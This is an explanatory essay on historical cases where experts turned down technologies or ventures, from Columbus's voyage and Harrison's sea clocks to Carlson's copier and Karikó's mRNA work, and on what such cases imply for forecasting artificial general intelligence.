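# When experts wrongly rejected a technology, and what such cases imply for forecasting AI

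## What it means for experts to reject a technology wrongly

Scientists and engineers have sometimes declared a technology impossible, or generations away, only a few years before it worked. Powered flight and nuclear energy are the standard examples. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), writers cite these cases against experts who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is impossible or many decades away. They usually argue that these experts are in much the same position as the leading scientists who dismissed flight and nuclear energy, and that their opinion therefore deserves little trust.

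Three writers gave the argument most of its present shape: the science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival. The reasoning is older. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on rockets in which he reminded readers that people had once thought flight impossible too. A reviewer in the journal *Nature* dismissed the rocket plans in March 1936 and added that "an analogy such as this may be misleading". Clarke mocks the reviewer in a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), with reason, since Sputnik flew twenty-one years after the review.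 But although the reviewer was wrong about rockets, he was right about the analogy, because the success of one supposedly impossible machine is a poor reason to expect another to work.

### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future*, Arthur C. Clarke divided the mistakes of past forecasters into two classes. The book began in 1961 as a series of essays for *Playboy*, according to his foreword (transcribed in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*).

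Clarke called the more common kind of mistake a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. His best-known example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against flying machines at about the time the Wright brothers were building one, although the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke thought the fault was more moral than intellectual, because the critics lacked the courage to believe what their own mathematics implied. His account of Newcomb does not quite fit that diagnosis, because he also writes that Newcomb reasoned about aerodynamics without understanding it. If Newcomb had never learned the published facts, his failing was ignorance rather than cowardice, and ignorance is easier to correct.

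The second class is the failure of imagination, which Clarke treats in the next chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*. The forecaster handles every available fact correctly but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never know their chemical composition. The spectroscope later made this possible by splitting light into its colours, which reveal the elements that emitted it. Clarke thinks nobody could have imagined the device, so he does not blame Comte for failing to. He also includes in this class the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy before anyone had discovered uranium fission.

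Clarke concludes that such breakthroughs "can never be anticipated" and that any picture of the future must leave room for them. It also follows, though he does not say so, that nobody can date the missing discovery. An enthusiast who promises it in ten years is guessing as much as a sceptic who says a hundred. A failure of imagination is therefore a reason for wide uncertainty about when a technology will come. A failure of nerve more directly supports the view that the technology is near, because the means already exist and only need to be put together. Anyone who likens today's AI sceptics to Newcomb is therefore assuming that the essential ideas for AGI are already known. Likening them to Rutherford doesn't require that assumption, but we can infer much less from it about when AGI will arrive.

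Clarke based what readers now call his first law on these examples. The law is that when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" says that something is possible, "he is almost certainly right", and when he says that it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". Clarke called this a "fact of observation". But "very probably wrong" is a claim about frequency, and Clarke gave striking cases without counting how often such scientists were right or wrong. His warning also applies only to claims of impossibility, so it does not cover an expert who expects AGI in forty years.

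Clarke's own forecasts show that someone who takes his law to heart can predict too much. *The Shape of the Future*, Michael Crichton's review for *The Harvard Crimson*, noted that Clarke looked "a mere fifty years ahead" and foresaw immortality and meetings with extraterrestrial intelligence. Neither had happened fifty years later. Crichton allowed that Clarke was not always serious about his predictions, and credited him with predicting a worldwide network of communications satellites as early as 1945. Still, a forecaster who resolves never to say "impossible" will make mistakes of this kind, and they rarely appear in books about the hazards of prophecy.

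### From flight to AGI

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in response to people who held that AGI was too distant for useful work on its safety, and that researchers could begin once some event showed it to be close. He replied that no such event would come. He argued that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows there is a fire, so nobody feels foolish walking out. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, but people can argue about what it means, and he expected the signs of approaching AGI to stay open to dispute until it arrived.

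Yudkowsky claims that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists closest to them. He argues that researchers who say "fifty years" often mean only "I don't see how to do it", a thought that feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, while most experts know only what is common knowledge in their field, and that researchers tend to judge difficulty by the labour their present tools demand, although those tools will improve. He also describes asking a conference panel, whose members had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

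Yudkowsky concludes that when experts call a technology "far off", this gives almost no information about when it will arrive. He does not claim that AGI is near, and he grants that people also called flight decades away when it really was. His conclusion would follow if experts said "far off" just as often two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it. A few remembered episodes are not enough to establish whether they do, because that depends on how often forecasts of each kind come true.

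Ord is more guarded. He writes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it" (quoted in the forum essay *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both men). This is advice about decisions, since a person can think the experts are probably right and still prepare for the case in which they are wrong, just as homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen.

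The reply shares that conclusion and questions only how much the cases add to it. Ord and Yudkowsky rely on the same three: Rutherford on atomic energy, Enrico Fermi on the nuclear chain reaction, and Wilbur Wright on flight. One clear case is enough to prove that an expert's denial can be wrong. Showing that such denials are usually wrong would take far more evidence, especially if Ord and Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts turned out to be wrong.

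### Impossible, distant, or not worth backing

People who retell these stories tend to confuse three things an expert might have done. A claim of impossibility is a claim that something cannot be done by any method. A claim of distance is that it can be done, but only after a long time. A refusal of support is a decision not to fund or otherwise back a venture, and it need not imply either claim. A committee may refuse a sound project because it costs too much, the applicant is unreliable, or the money is already spent.

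Suppose that in 1980 a ministry asks a chemist about a battery light enough to power a passenger aircraft. She answers that it is physically possible, that it will take about fifty years, and that the ministry should not fund the company asking for a grant. The company goes bankrupt in 1984. In 1995 a different team, using a different material, flies the aircraft. The chemist was right that the battery was possible, wrong about the date by thirty-five years, and right to advise against the grant. A newspaper could truthfully report in 1995 that she had "rejected the electric airliner", but readers would learn almost nothing about her judgement from that.

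Experts sometimes blur the difference between calling a technology impossible and calling it far off. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years". This was a claim about timing, so anyone who scores it should ask how many years he meant.

Claims about how far away a technology is are also harder to judge right or wrong than they seem. Suppose a technology has a one-in-twenty chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a decade without success, or just before the technology arrives. A forecaster who says "twenty years, on average" just before it arrives has the odds exactly right but will appear badly wrong. It would also be a mistake to take "twenty years" as permission to wait that long,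 because the chance that the technology arrives within twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A spread of probabilities over years summarizes such a forecast much better than an average does.

### Two kinds of error, and how often each occurs

A wrongful rejection, or false negative, is turning down or ruling out something that later works. A wrongful acceptance, or false positive, is backing or predicting something that then fails or does not arrive. "Wrongful" describes only the outcome, so a judgment can be wrongful even when the reasoning behind it was sound, as it was for the forecaster with the die.

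Avoiding one of the two errors tends to produce more of the other. A panel that never wants to miss a success can approve everything, but it will fund many failures. Judging a panel or a profession requires the base rate of each error, which is the share of all comparable cases in which it occurs. Suppose a panel considers 1,000 proposals and rejects 900, of which 9 later succeed elsewhere. It backs the other 100, and 60 of them work. Its rejections were wrong 1 percent of the time and its acceptances 40 percent of the time. A historian who starts from the 69 successes, however, will find that the panel rejected 9 of them, or 13 percent.

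The 13 percent and the 1 percent are based on the same nine mistakes. The 1 percent is the relevant figure for someone who has just heard an expert dismiss a new idea, because it measures how often such dismissals turn out wrong. People find the famous cases by starting with a technology that succeeded, such as aircraft, and then looking up who doubted it.

### Five questions to ask of each case

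The cases differ so much that a bare list of them is hard to use. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who spoke, and did they speak for a majority? Clarke writes that scientists around 1900 were "almost unanimous" against flight, and supports this with quotations from two astronomers. An expert consensus is the view of most people with relevant knowledge at the time, and a famous person's opinion may or may not match it.

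2. What exactly did they claim? Wording shifts as a story travels. Ord and Yudkowsky have Wilbur Wright putting flight fifty years away, while a later web page, If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, gives the figure as a thousand. Forecasts about AI have a similar problem even when everyone quotes them accurately. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord includes among fourteen common mistakes "Forecasting very different things while using the same words".

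3. How confident were they? Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten percent, which is far more than most listeners would have supposed. A commenter in the discussion of *Failures in technology forecasting* objects that this hardly helps the public, since a sound estimate that leaves everyone with the wrong impression does the same damage as a bad one. That is true of the damage. It matters all the same which of the two happened, because asking for a number can cure bad wording and cannot cure bad judgement.

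4. Was the stated reason mistaken? Some experts gave reasons that a colleague down the corridor could have corrected. Others reasoned well from what anyone then knew, and a later discovery overtook them. The two cases call for different degrees of distrust in the next expert, and an expert who gives no reason at all leaves nothing to check.

5. How soon did the thing succeed, and by what route? In the thirteenth century the friar Roger Bacon wrote of a flying machine in which a seated man would "beat the air with his artificial wings", and Clarke counts the prophecy as fulfilled. A neighbour who told Bacon that nobody then living would see such a machine would have been right with six centuries to spare. And the aircraft that finally flew had fixed wings and a petrol engine, so a neighbour who objected only to the flapping would have had a point as well.

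## Columbus and the commissions that turned him down

The men who examined Christopher Columbus's plan in Portugal and Castile in the 1480s knew that the Earth was round, although in the popular story they thought it was flat. They objected mainly that Asia lay much too far to the west for any ship of the time to reach, and they were right. Columbus and his crews would probably have died at sea if a continent that nobody in the dispute knew about had not been in the way.

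### Eight years of asking

Columbus was a largely self-taught Genoese sailor who had settled in Lisbon and traded along the coast of West Africa. Others before him had supposed there was land across the Atlantic. The historian Helen Wallis, in *What Columbus Knew*, sees his originality in his conviction that ships could reach Asia by crossing it, and in his determination to prove this by making the voyage.

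In about 1484 Columbus took his plan to King João II of Portugal, who passed it to a committee of experts. Its leading member was José Vizinho, a court physician and astronomer whom the king had sent to the Gulf of Guinea to measure the height of the sun. The other members were the bishop of Ceuta, a second physician named Rodrigo and a mathematician named Moisés. Some lists add the Nuremberg cosmographer Martin Behaim. That would be odd, because someone wrote to João in July 1493 offering Behaim for almost the same voyage, not knowing that Columbus had already returned.

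The committee turned Columbus down. The Portuguese historian João de Barros, whom Wallis quotes, wrote in 1552 that the experts thought his words "vain, simply founded on imagination". Modern historians usually add that the experts judged his estimate of the distance to be about a quarter of the true figure. Columbus still stayed on useful terms with Vizinho and obtained from him a translated set of astronomical tables, which he carried across the Atlantic.

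Columbus moved to Castile in 1485. Queen Isabella received him the next year and referred the plan to a commission under Hernando de Talavera, a prior and her confessor. According to Wallis, the commission met at Salamanca in 1486–87 and again in 1491 at Santa Fe, the camp from which the royal army was besieging Granada. It advised against the voyage, but the crown did not send Columbus away. It gave him about 14,000 maravedís in the first year, roughly a sailor's annual wage, and another 10,000 in 1489. Later it sent 20,000 more so that he could buy clothes and return to court.

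Meanwhile João II had invited Columbus back to Lisbon. Columbus was there in December 1488 when Bartolomeu Dias returned from rounding the southern tip of Africa. Portugal now had good reason to think it could reach India by sailing east, and the king lost interest in a western route.

Granada fell in January 1492. Talavera's council still found the plan implausible, and the royal advisers also thought Columbus was asking for too much. He left to seek support in France, but about two leagues into the journey one of the queen's officers caught up with him and brought him back. He and the crown reached their agreement, the Capitulations of Santa Fe, on 17 April.

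### How much of this is certain

Most of what we know about the two commissions comes from people who wrote decades later, some of whom had reasons to take sides. The fullest account is a biography by Columbus's younger son, Fernando. It appeared only in 1571, more than thirty years after Fernando's death, in an Italian translation that Wallis describes as marred by later insertions. The family had spent years suing the crown over the privileges it had promised Columbus, so Fernando had a motive to make his father look wise and the examiners foolish. Bartolomé de las Casas wrote the other long account, but his history is closely related to Fernando's, so the two may not be independent evidence where they agree.

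The early writers disagree about the verdict. Andrés Bernáldez, a chronicler and friend of Columbus, wrote that most of the astronomers and courtiers the Spanish monarchs consulted thought Columbus was telling the truth. Fernando claimed that João II of Portugal found the arguments excellent but hesitated over the expense and the terms. He added that the king then secretly sent a ship to try the route without Columbus, and that its crew came back laughing at the idea. This account is hard to reconcile with that of Barros, who wrote that the king's experts dismissed the plan as fantasy.

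The dates are also unreliable. The Spanish study *Colon en España* says that writers have made a novel of these years rather than a history. It quotes the American historian William Prescott, who found the early authors so contradictory that he despaired of establishing the order of events before the first voyage. The rejections themselves and the size of Columbus's error are better established than any speech supposedly made at Salamanca.

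### What the examiners objected to

Fernando lists the objections he says his father met in Castile, and they vary widely in quality. Some commissioners argued that skilled sailors had been crossing the seas for thousands of years, so one man was unlikely to know something they had all missed. Others thought the world was so large that a ship might not reach the far end of India in three years. Still others said a ship that sailed far enough west would be going down the curve of the globe and could never climb back up. Some cited St Augustine, who had denied that anyone lived on the opposite side of the Earth, and some cited the old belief that the tropics were too hot to live in.

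Fernando adds that Spain had few cosmographers, that those on the commission were not very good, and that his father held back part of his reasoning for fear that someone would steal the plan, as the Portuguese had tried to do. If Columbus did hold back part of his reasoning, the commission judged an incomplete proposal.

Wallis describes a more serious argument, about how much of the globe was land. One school, which drew on Aristotle and Roger Bacon, believed that Europe, Asia and Africa stretched so far around the Earth that only a narrow sea separated Spain from India. Another followed the Spanish scholar Paul of Burgos (d. 1435), who taught that the inhabited land could cover no more than half of the sphere. The Spanish cosmographers sided with Paul. An Italian observer, Alessandro Geraldini, pointed out that the Portuguese had by then followed the African coast deep into the southern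 hemisphere, where there should have been no land under Paul's theory. Geraldini was right that the theory was wrong, but Africa's length from north to south was poor evidence for Asia's width from west to east, which was what mattered to Columbus.

### The distance to Japan, step by step

To calculate how far he had to sail, Columbus needed the length of a degree (1/360 of the way around the Earth) and the number of degrees of ocean between Spain and Asia. He underestimated both, which made the voyage look shorter than it was.

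For the length of a degree he relied on al-Farghani, a ninth-century Arab astronomer, whose figure he found in the *Imago Mundi*, a geography that the French cardinal Pierre d'Ailly had written in about 1410. Al-Farghani gave 56⅔ miles. He meant Arabic miles, which modern writers put at somewhere between 1.83 and 1.96 kilometres, so his degree was between 104 and 111 kilometres long. The true value is about 111. Columbus assumed that the miles were Italian, and an Italian mile was only about 1.48 kilometres. His degree therefore came to

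56⅔ × 1.48 km ≈ 84 km,

and his Earth to 360 × 84, or about 30,200 kilometres around. The true circumference is about 40,000.

Columbus claimed to have checked the figure himself, and one of his notes suggests how a check could have gone wrong. Wallis points out that Columbus recorded the Cape of Good Hope at 45 degrees south, when it lies at about 35. Dividing a known sailing distance by too many degrees makes each degree too short. On the run from Lisbon to the Cape, this error would shorten a degree by about an eighth.

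Most scholars based their estimate of the ocean's width on the ancient geographer Ptolemy, who had Europe and Asia covering 180 degrees, or half the globe. That was already too much, as the true figure from Spain to the coast of China is about 130. Columbus preferred Ptolemy's predecessor Marinus of Tyre, who made it 225. He also argued that Asia extended farther east than either man had known, and he relied on Marco Polo, who had placed Japan some 1,500 miles off the Chinese coast. Historians reconstruct his subtraction roughly as follows.

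| Step | Degrees of ocean left |
|---|---|
| The full circle | 360 |
| Less 225 for Europe and Asia, after Marinus | 135 |
| Less about 28 for Asian lands that Marinus had not known | 107 |
| Less about 30 from China out to Japan | 77 |
| Less about 9 for starting from the Canary Islands | 68 |
| Less about 8, to reach the distance historians attribute to him | 60 |

A degree of longitude gets shorter away from the equator. At the latitude of the Canaries, about 28 degrees north, it is 88 percent as long as at the equator. On Columbus's small Earth that made it about 40 nautical miles, so the 60 degrees he put between the Canaries and Japan came to 2,400 nautical miles. Japan is actually about 200 degrees west of the Canaries, and a degree at that latitude is about 53 nautical miles, so the real distance is about 10,600 nautical miles.

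Columbus's estimate of the distance was too low by a factor of 4.4. His confusion over miles is the better-known mistake, but it accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. He also overestimated how far east Asia extends, which accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3. Correcting the miles alone would have raised his estimate only to about 3,200.

The examiners could therefore reject his calculation without knowing the true size of the Earth. An examiner who accepted Columbus's undersized globe but kept Ptolemy's 180 degrees of land would still have found about 6,800 nautical miles of open sea between the Canaries and the Asian mainland. If he also believed Marco Polo about Japan, the crossing would have been roughly 1,200 miles shorter, but still more than twice Columbus's figure. The Portuguese experts do not seem to have believed Marco Polo, since Barros lists the island of Japan among the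 things they thought Columbus had imagined.

This reconstruction depends heavily on notes in the margins of Columbus's books, and scholars dispute some of them. In *New controversies on Columbus' “cosmographic” ideas*, Peñaloza and Marcos re-examined two rival translations of a phrase in one such note, which Columbus or his brother Bartholomew supposedly wrote in their copy of the *Imago Mundi*. Individual rows of the table could be off by several degrees, but the plan would still fail because no plausible correction brings 2,400 close to 10,600.

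### Why he came back

Columbus left the Canary island of La Gomera on 6 September 1492 and reached the Bahamas on 12 October. He had expected to find Japan about 60 degrees west of La Gomera. The Bahamas happen to be about 57 degrees west of it, so he met land close to where he had predicted, even though his calculation was badly mistaken.

Columbus took this as proof. He first thought Cuba was Japan, and later had his men swear that it was part of a mainland. Wallis writes that Columbus died in 1506 still believing he had reached Asia. His son Fernando conceded in the biography that the West Indies had turned out to be closer to Europe than to China.

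The direct course from La Gomera to the Bahamas is about 3,100 nautical miles, so the fleet averaged about 86 a day. At that rate, the crossing to Japan would have taken four months with no land on the way, and historians generally think that no ship of the time could have carried enough food and fresh water for it. The commissioners who spoke of three years had greatly overestimated the time needed. But they were right that the ships could not reach Japan, and that was all that mattered for the decision.

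A western sea route to Asia did exist. Ferdinand Magellan's expedition completed it in 1521 by sailing through a strait at the southern end of South America and across the Pacific. Columbus had proposed a much shorter voyage of a few weeks over open water to Japan.

Columbus understood the Atlantic winds better than his critics may have realised. He sailed south to the Canaries before turning west, so that the trade winds were behind him, and he came home farther north, where the winds blow toward Europe. His knowledge of those winds was incomplete, and he was lucky to miss the calms and the hurricanes. Still, choosing that route was good seamanship, and it helped him even though his geography was wrong.

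### Where the flat Earth came from

Greek scholars had worked out that the Earth is a sphere, and educated Europeans never lost the knowledge. Even the sillier objections in Fernando's list assume a round Earth, such as the worry about sailing back up the curve of the globe. St Augustine likewise doubted whether people lived on the other side of the Earth, and so whether any descendants of Adam could have crossed the ocean to get there.

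The American author Washington Irving did most to turn this into a story about a flat Earth. In the 1820s the American minister in Madrid invited him to Spain to translate a new collection of documents about Columbus. Irving wrote a biography instead and published it in 1828. Where the documents lacked detail or were dull, he supplied what he thought must have happened. In the book's central scene, the hearing at Salamanca, he portrays Columbus as a lone man of reason facing bigoted friars who quote Scripture and the Church Fathers against him. In one of the passages they quote, the early Christian writer Lactantius mocks the idea of a round Earth.

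Irving was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that other members of the council accepted that the Earth was a globe and argued about its size. He also wrote that the voyage owed its success to two errors, overestimating the length of Asia and underestimating the size of the Earth. Later authors left out these passages and kept his account of the friars. In his 1874 history of the conflict between religion and science, John Draper wrote that churchmen condemned the plan as irreligious, and he did not mention that Columbus had underestimated the distance. Andrew White repeated the story in a similar book in 1896, and it spread from there to schools.

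In Draper's version of the Columbus story, the experts are ignorant and the outsider is right, so the natural lesson is to trust outsiders. The better-documented version doesn't support that lesson, because the experts estimated the distance to Asia more accurately than Columbus did, and he was lucky that the Americas lay in the way.

### The explorer whom Portugal did license

The Portuguese crown was willing to let people sail west. In 1486, about two years after rejecting Columbus, João II licensed a westward voyage by Ferdinand van Olmen, a Fleming whom the Portuguese called Fernão Dulmo and who lived on Terceira in the Azores. Driftwood washed up there when the wind blew from the west for a long time, and the islanders concluded that there must be land in that direction.

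Van Olmen asked for permission to find "a large island, islands or a mainland", which he presumed to be the legendary Island of the Seven Cities. His partner, João Afonso do Estreito of Madeira, was to raise the money. They planned to leave by March 1487 with two caravels and provisions for six months. Van Olmen would command for the first forty days, and Estreito after that. In return they wanted the hereditary right to govern whatever they found.

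Nobody knows what happened next. The Belgian historian Charles Verlinden thinks the crews died at sea. Other evidence places van Olmen on Terceira in June 1487, and he may never have left. If the ships did sail, they had a worse route than Columbus, because a fleet heading west from the Azores in winter sails against the prevailing winds.

Two differences between the proposals help to explain the king's choices. Van Olmen's letters patent stated that he would pay for the attempt himself, whereas Columbus wanted the crown to pay. Van Olmen was also looking for unknown land at an unknown distance, so his plan did not depend, as Columbus's did, on a mistaken figure for the size of the Earth. Two decisions are too few to show which difference mattered more. But João II was plainly willing to let people search the western ocean, and he refused to pay for this particular search on Columbus's terms.

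### Why Spain paid against advice

Luis de Santángel, who kept King Ferdinand's privy purse, is usually credited with changing Isabella's mind. He played a key role in arranging the finance, according to Early Modern Spain's *Introduction to the Letters from America*, and put up a large part of it himself, according to American Journeys, an online collection of documents on early exploration. We have to rely on Fernando for what Santángel told the queen.

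In Fernando's account, Santángel made his case to Isabella without trying to prove that the experts had the distance wrong. He told her that Columbus needed only 2,500 crowns to fit out a fleet and wanted no reward except from what he discovered. He said that Spain would suffer if another prince accepted the offer and it succeeded, while nobody would think less of Isabella for backing a voyage that failed. He offered to advance the money so that she would not have to pledge her jewels.

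The crown's stake was even smaller than it looked, because two of the ships came from a penalty. The royal council had sentenced some residents of the port of Palos to serve the crown for two months with two armed caravels at their own expense, and the monarchs assigned these to Columbus. The enormous rewards they promised him depended on his finding something. He would then become admiral, viceroy and governor, and keep a tenth of all revenue from the new lands. He could also put up an eighth of the cost of any trading venture there and take an eighth of the profit.

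An expected-value sum makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose that the crown loses the full 2,500 crowns if Columbus finds nothing, and that a success brings in revenue worth 100 times the stake, or 250,000 crowns. Columbus takes a tenth, which leaves the crown 225,000. If *p* is the chance of success, the crown's expected gain is

225,000 × *p* − 2,500.

This is positive whenever *p* is above 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. An adviser who was 97 percent sure of failure should still have recommended the voyage, since at *p* = 3 percent the expected gain is 4,250 crowns. Santángel's point about rivals slightly strengthens the case. If a refusal meant an even chance that another king would send Columbus, and a rival's success would cost Spain 50,000 crowns, refusing carried an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.5 × 50,000, or 750 crowns.

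The values for the prize and the rival are invented, and the answer depends on them. If a success were worth only ten times the stake, *p* would have to be above 11 percent. The expected return is also negative if the chance of success is small enough. At half a percent, with the original 250,000-crown prize, the crown's expected loss is 1,375.

The experts had shown that Columbus had almost no chance of reaching Japan, so no realistic prize for getting there would have justified the money. The case for paying depended on the chance of finding anything valuable, and the distance to Japan had little bearing on whether there was something nearer. Fernando says that his father hoped to come upon some profitable island or continent on the way to India. The monarchs' grant of 30 April, which Wallis calls conveniently vague, authorised Columbus to discover and acquire "certain islands and mainland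 in the Ocean Sea", and did not require the land to be Asia.

Wallis concludes that the voyage "would never have won backers had the truth been known". That may be so, since Columbus attracted backers with the prospect of wealth from China and Japan. But Van Olmen's licence shows that a king would at least permit a search for unknown islands, and a queen might have paid 2,500 crowns for one.

The obvious weakness in Santángel's reasoning is that anyone with a cheap plan and a large enough promise can use it. Fernando himself names several men who had looked for land in the west and found none, including a pilot called Vicente Dias, who sailed repeatedly on a Genoese merchant's money. Suppose the crown had backed twenty such ventures at 2,500 crowns each, every one with an independent 3 percent chance of the 250,000-crown prize. It would have come out well ahead on average, but the chance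 that all twenty failed would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. A ruler who follows this policy has to be able to afford the losses and expect to look foolish for a long time, possibly forever.

The sum also counts only the crown's money. It leaves out the ninety or so men aboard, who risked their lives, and the people already living in the Americas, to whom Spain's success brought conquest, forced labour and epidemics.

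### Did the experts make a mistake?

The commissions in Lisbon and Castile refused to support Columbus. To do so, they only had to judge that his ships could not cover the distance and that the crown should not pay for them to try, not that nobody could ever cross the ocean. A few of the Castilian objections went further, such as the false claim that a ship could not sail back up the globe. If Fernando reports these objections fairly, some members of the commission reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

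Whether the experts were wrong to reject Columbus's venture depends on how we define it. He proposed to reach Asia by a short voyage west, and that plan failed. But if the venture was to sail west and see what was there, it succeeded, and Spain gained an empire it would have missed by following the experts' advice.

Columbus is therefore a poor example of experts being wrong about what is possible. The commissions' mistake, if they made one, was to reject the voyage just because the argument for it was bad. They could not have calculated that America was there. But driftwood was washing ashore in the Azores, mapmakers were drawing islands in the western ocean, and João II had already licensed a man to look for them. An adviser could have told Isabella that Columbus would not reach Japan but might find something else, and that 2,500 crowns was a fair price for finding out.

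## Refused inventions and measured errors of funders and reviewers

After a Portuguese king refused his plan to sail west, Ferdinand Magellan took it to the Spanish crown, as Columbus had done. Three later inventors also met refusals: the English clockmaker John Harrison for his sea clocks, the American patent specialist Chester Carlson for dry copying, and the Hungarian-born biochemist Katalin Karikó for her research on messenger RNA. The people who turned them down doubted that the result was worth having, preferred another way of getting it, or wanted more proof, but they seldom claimed that it was impossible.

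### Magellan's second king

Magellan was a Portuguese soldier who had served in India and Morocco. He and the cosmographer Rui Faleiro repeatedly asked King Manuel I to back a voyage to the Spice Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, and Manuel refused every time. In late 1517 both men moved to Seville and proposed the voyage to the Casa de Contratación, which managed the Spanish crown's overseas expeditions. King Charles approved it on 22 March 1518.

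Historians have to infer Manuel's reasons. His ships already sailed to Asia around Africa and had reached the Spice Islands in 1512, so a second route offered Portugal very little. He also had a low opinion of Magellan and had turned down his request for a larger allowance. There is little sign that he thought the voyage impossible. He had a spy in Seville reporting on the preparations, and he would have had little reason to pay for that if he thought the fleet was certain to fail.

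Castile, unlike Portugal, had a reason to want the route. The Treaty of Tordesillas (1494) had divided the world outside Europe between the two crowns, and Faleiro promised to prove that the Spice Islands fell in the Spanish half. He was wrong by about six degrees of longitude, an error that nobody could detect with the instruments of the time. He and Magellan also expected to find a strait into the Pacific near 40 degrees south, but it lies at about 52 degrees. Magellan died in a fight in the Philippines. One of the five ships sailed around the world and returned in September 1522 with 18 of the roughly 270 men who had set out.

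The route was too long for regular trade, so Manuel was right about its commercial value. But the voyage gave Spain a claim to the islands. In 1529 Manuel's son João III paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give it up, although the islands had been on the Portuguese side all along.

### Harrison and the Board of Longitude

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree, and appointed commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the entries. One approach was to carry a clock set to London time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time in London when the sun is highest over his ship can work out how far east or west of London he is. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage to the West Indies the clock could gain or lose no more than about 2.9 seconds a day (120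 seconds ÷ 42 days).

Isaac Newton told Parliament that finding longitude at sea with a watch was sound in theory, but that "such a Watch hath not yet been made" because of the ship's motion and changes of temperature. That stayed true for another 45 years, though he did not say that such a watch was impossible or far off.

The Board paid Harrison on and off from 1737 to build a series of clocks, though people remember it for rejecting him. They quarrelled over the prize. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, lost about five seconds on the way to Jamaica in 1761–62. The commissioners suspected luck and asked for another trial. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch was off by 39 seconds, or about 10 nautical miles, a third of the error the rules allowed.

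Harrison still had to wait for half of the money until he had explained the mechanism and other makers had copied it. The original act required a method that was practicable and useful at sea, and the commissioners argued that a single watch, which had taken a master craftsman years to build, was not yet a method. Their worry was reasonable, but the demand for copies came only after Harrison had met the standard of accuracy, so he had some cause to feel cheated.

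The Board also had a rival method to consider, called lunar distances, in which the navigator measures the angle between the moon and a star and finds the time in London from a table. Nevil Maskelyne, who had worked on this method, joined the Board as Astronomer Royal in 1765. He tested Harrison's watch at Greenwich and reported that sailors could not rely on it. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall finished a copy in 1769, and James Cook praised it after carrying it on his second Pacific voyage. Parliament paid Harrison a further £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80, which brought his total from public funds to about £23,000. Maskelyne's method also worked, and navigators went on using it for decades because few of them could afford a good timekeeper.

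### Carlson's twenty refusals

Carlson and an assistant made their first dry copy in a rented room in Queens, New York, on 22 October 1938. They rubbed a sulphur-coated plate to charge it, then shone a light on it through a glass slide with writing in ink. The light drained the charge except where the ink blocked it, so powder dusted onto the plate stuck only to the image of the writing. They then transferred the powder to waxed paper. Over the next few years Carlson offered the process to more than twenty companies, including IBM, General Electric and Kodak, and they all declined. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio, agreed to develop it in return for a share of the proceeds.

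Companies that had watched the demonstration could see that the process worked, but the image was smudged, the method was slow, and offices already had carbon paper and photographic copying machines. The companies badly underestimated the eventual demand, but they were right that a great deal of work remained. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later renamed itself Xerox, took a licence and had spent about $75 million on the process by 1960, when its first successful office copier reached customers. This was about twice what it earned from its regular business in the same period. A company that said no in 1940 missed a hugely profitable product but also avoided twenty years of spending with no assurance of success.

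### Karikó's grant applications

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. Karikó wanted to make mRNA in the laboratory and give it to patients, so that their cells would produce a protein they needed. In 1990 she applied for funding to pursue this at the University of Pennsylvania. She didn't get it, and she kept failing to win grants. The university demoted her in 1995.

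Funders rarely publish reviewers' reports, so much of what we know about the objections comes from Karikó. The main objections were that mRNA breaks down quickly and is hard to get into cells, and that laboratory-made mRNA provoked inflammation. Many scientists also thought DNA was more promising for gene therapy. These objections were accurate in 1990, but they did not justify concluding that mRNA would never make a medicine.

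In the late 1990s Karikó met the immunologist Drew Weissman at a departmental photocopier. They reported in 2005 that swapping one of mRNA's building blocks for a close chemical relative largely prevented the inflammation. Weissman's grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, helped to pay for this work, so the public system that kept refusing Karikó did support the discovery through him. Other groups solved the delivery problem by wrapping the molecule in tiny droplets of fat. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines in December 2020, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

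| Venture | Main ground for refusal | Who else could say yes | From refusal to working result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan and Faleiro | Little value to Portugal, which had its own route | In practice, one crown | About 5 years |
| Harrison | One watch was not yet a method; lunar distances were a rival | Parliament and the king | About 10 years |
| Carlson | Doubtful demand, crude process | Dozens of companies and institutes | About 20 years |
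| Karikó | Feasibility; DNA was a rival | Several public funders, foundations and companies | About 30 years |

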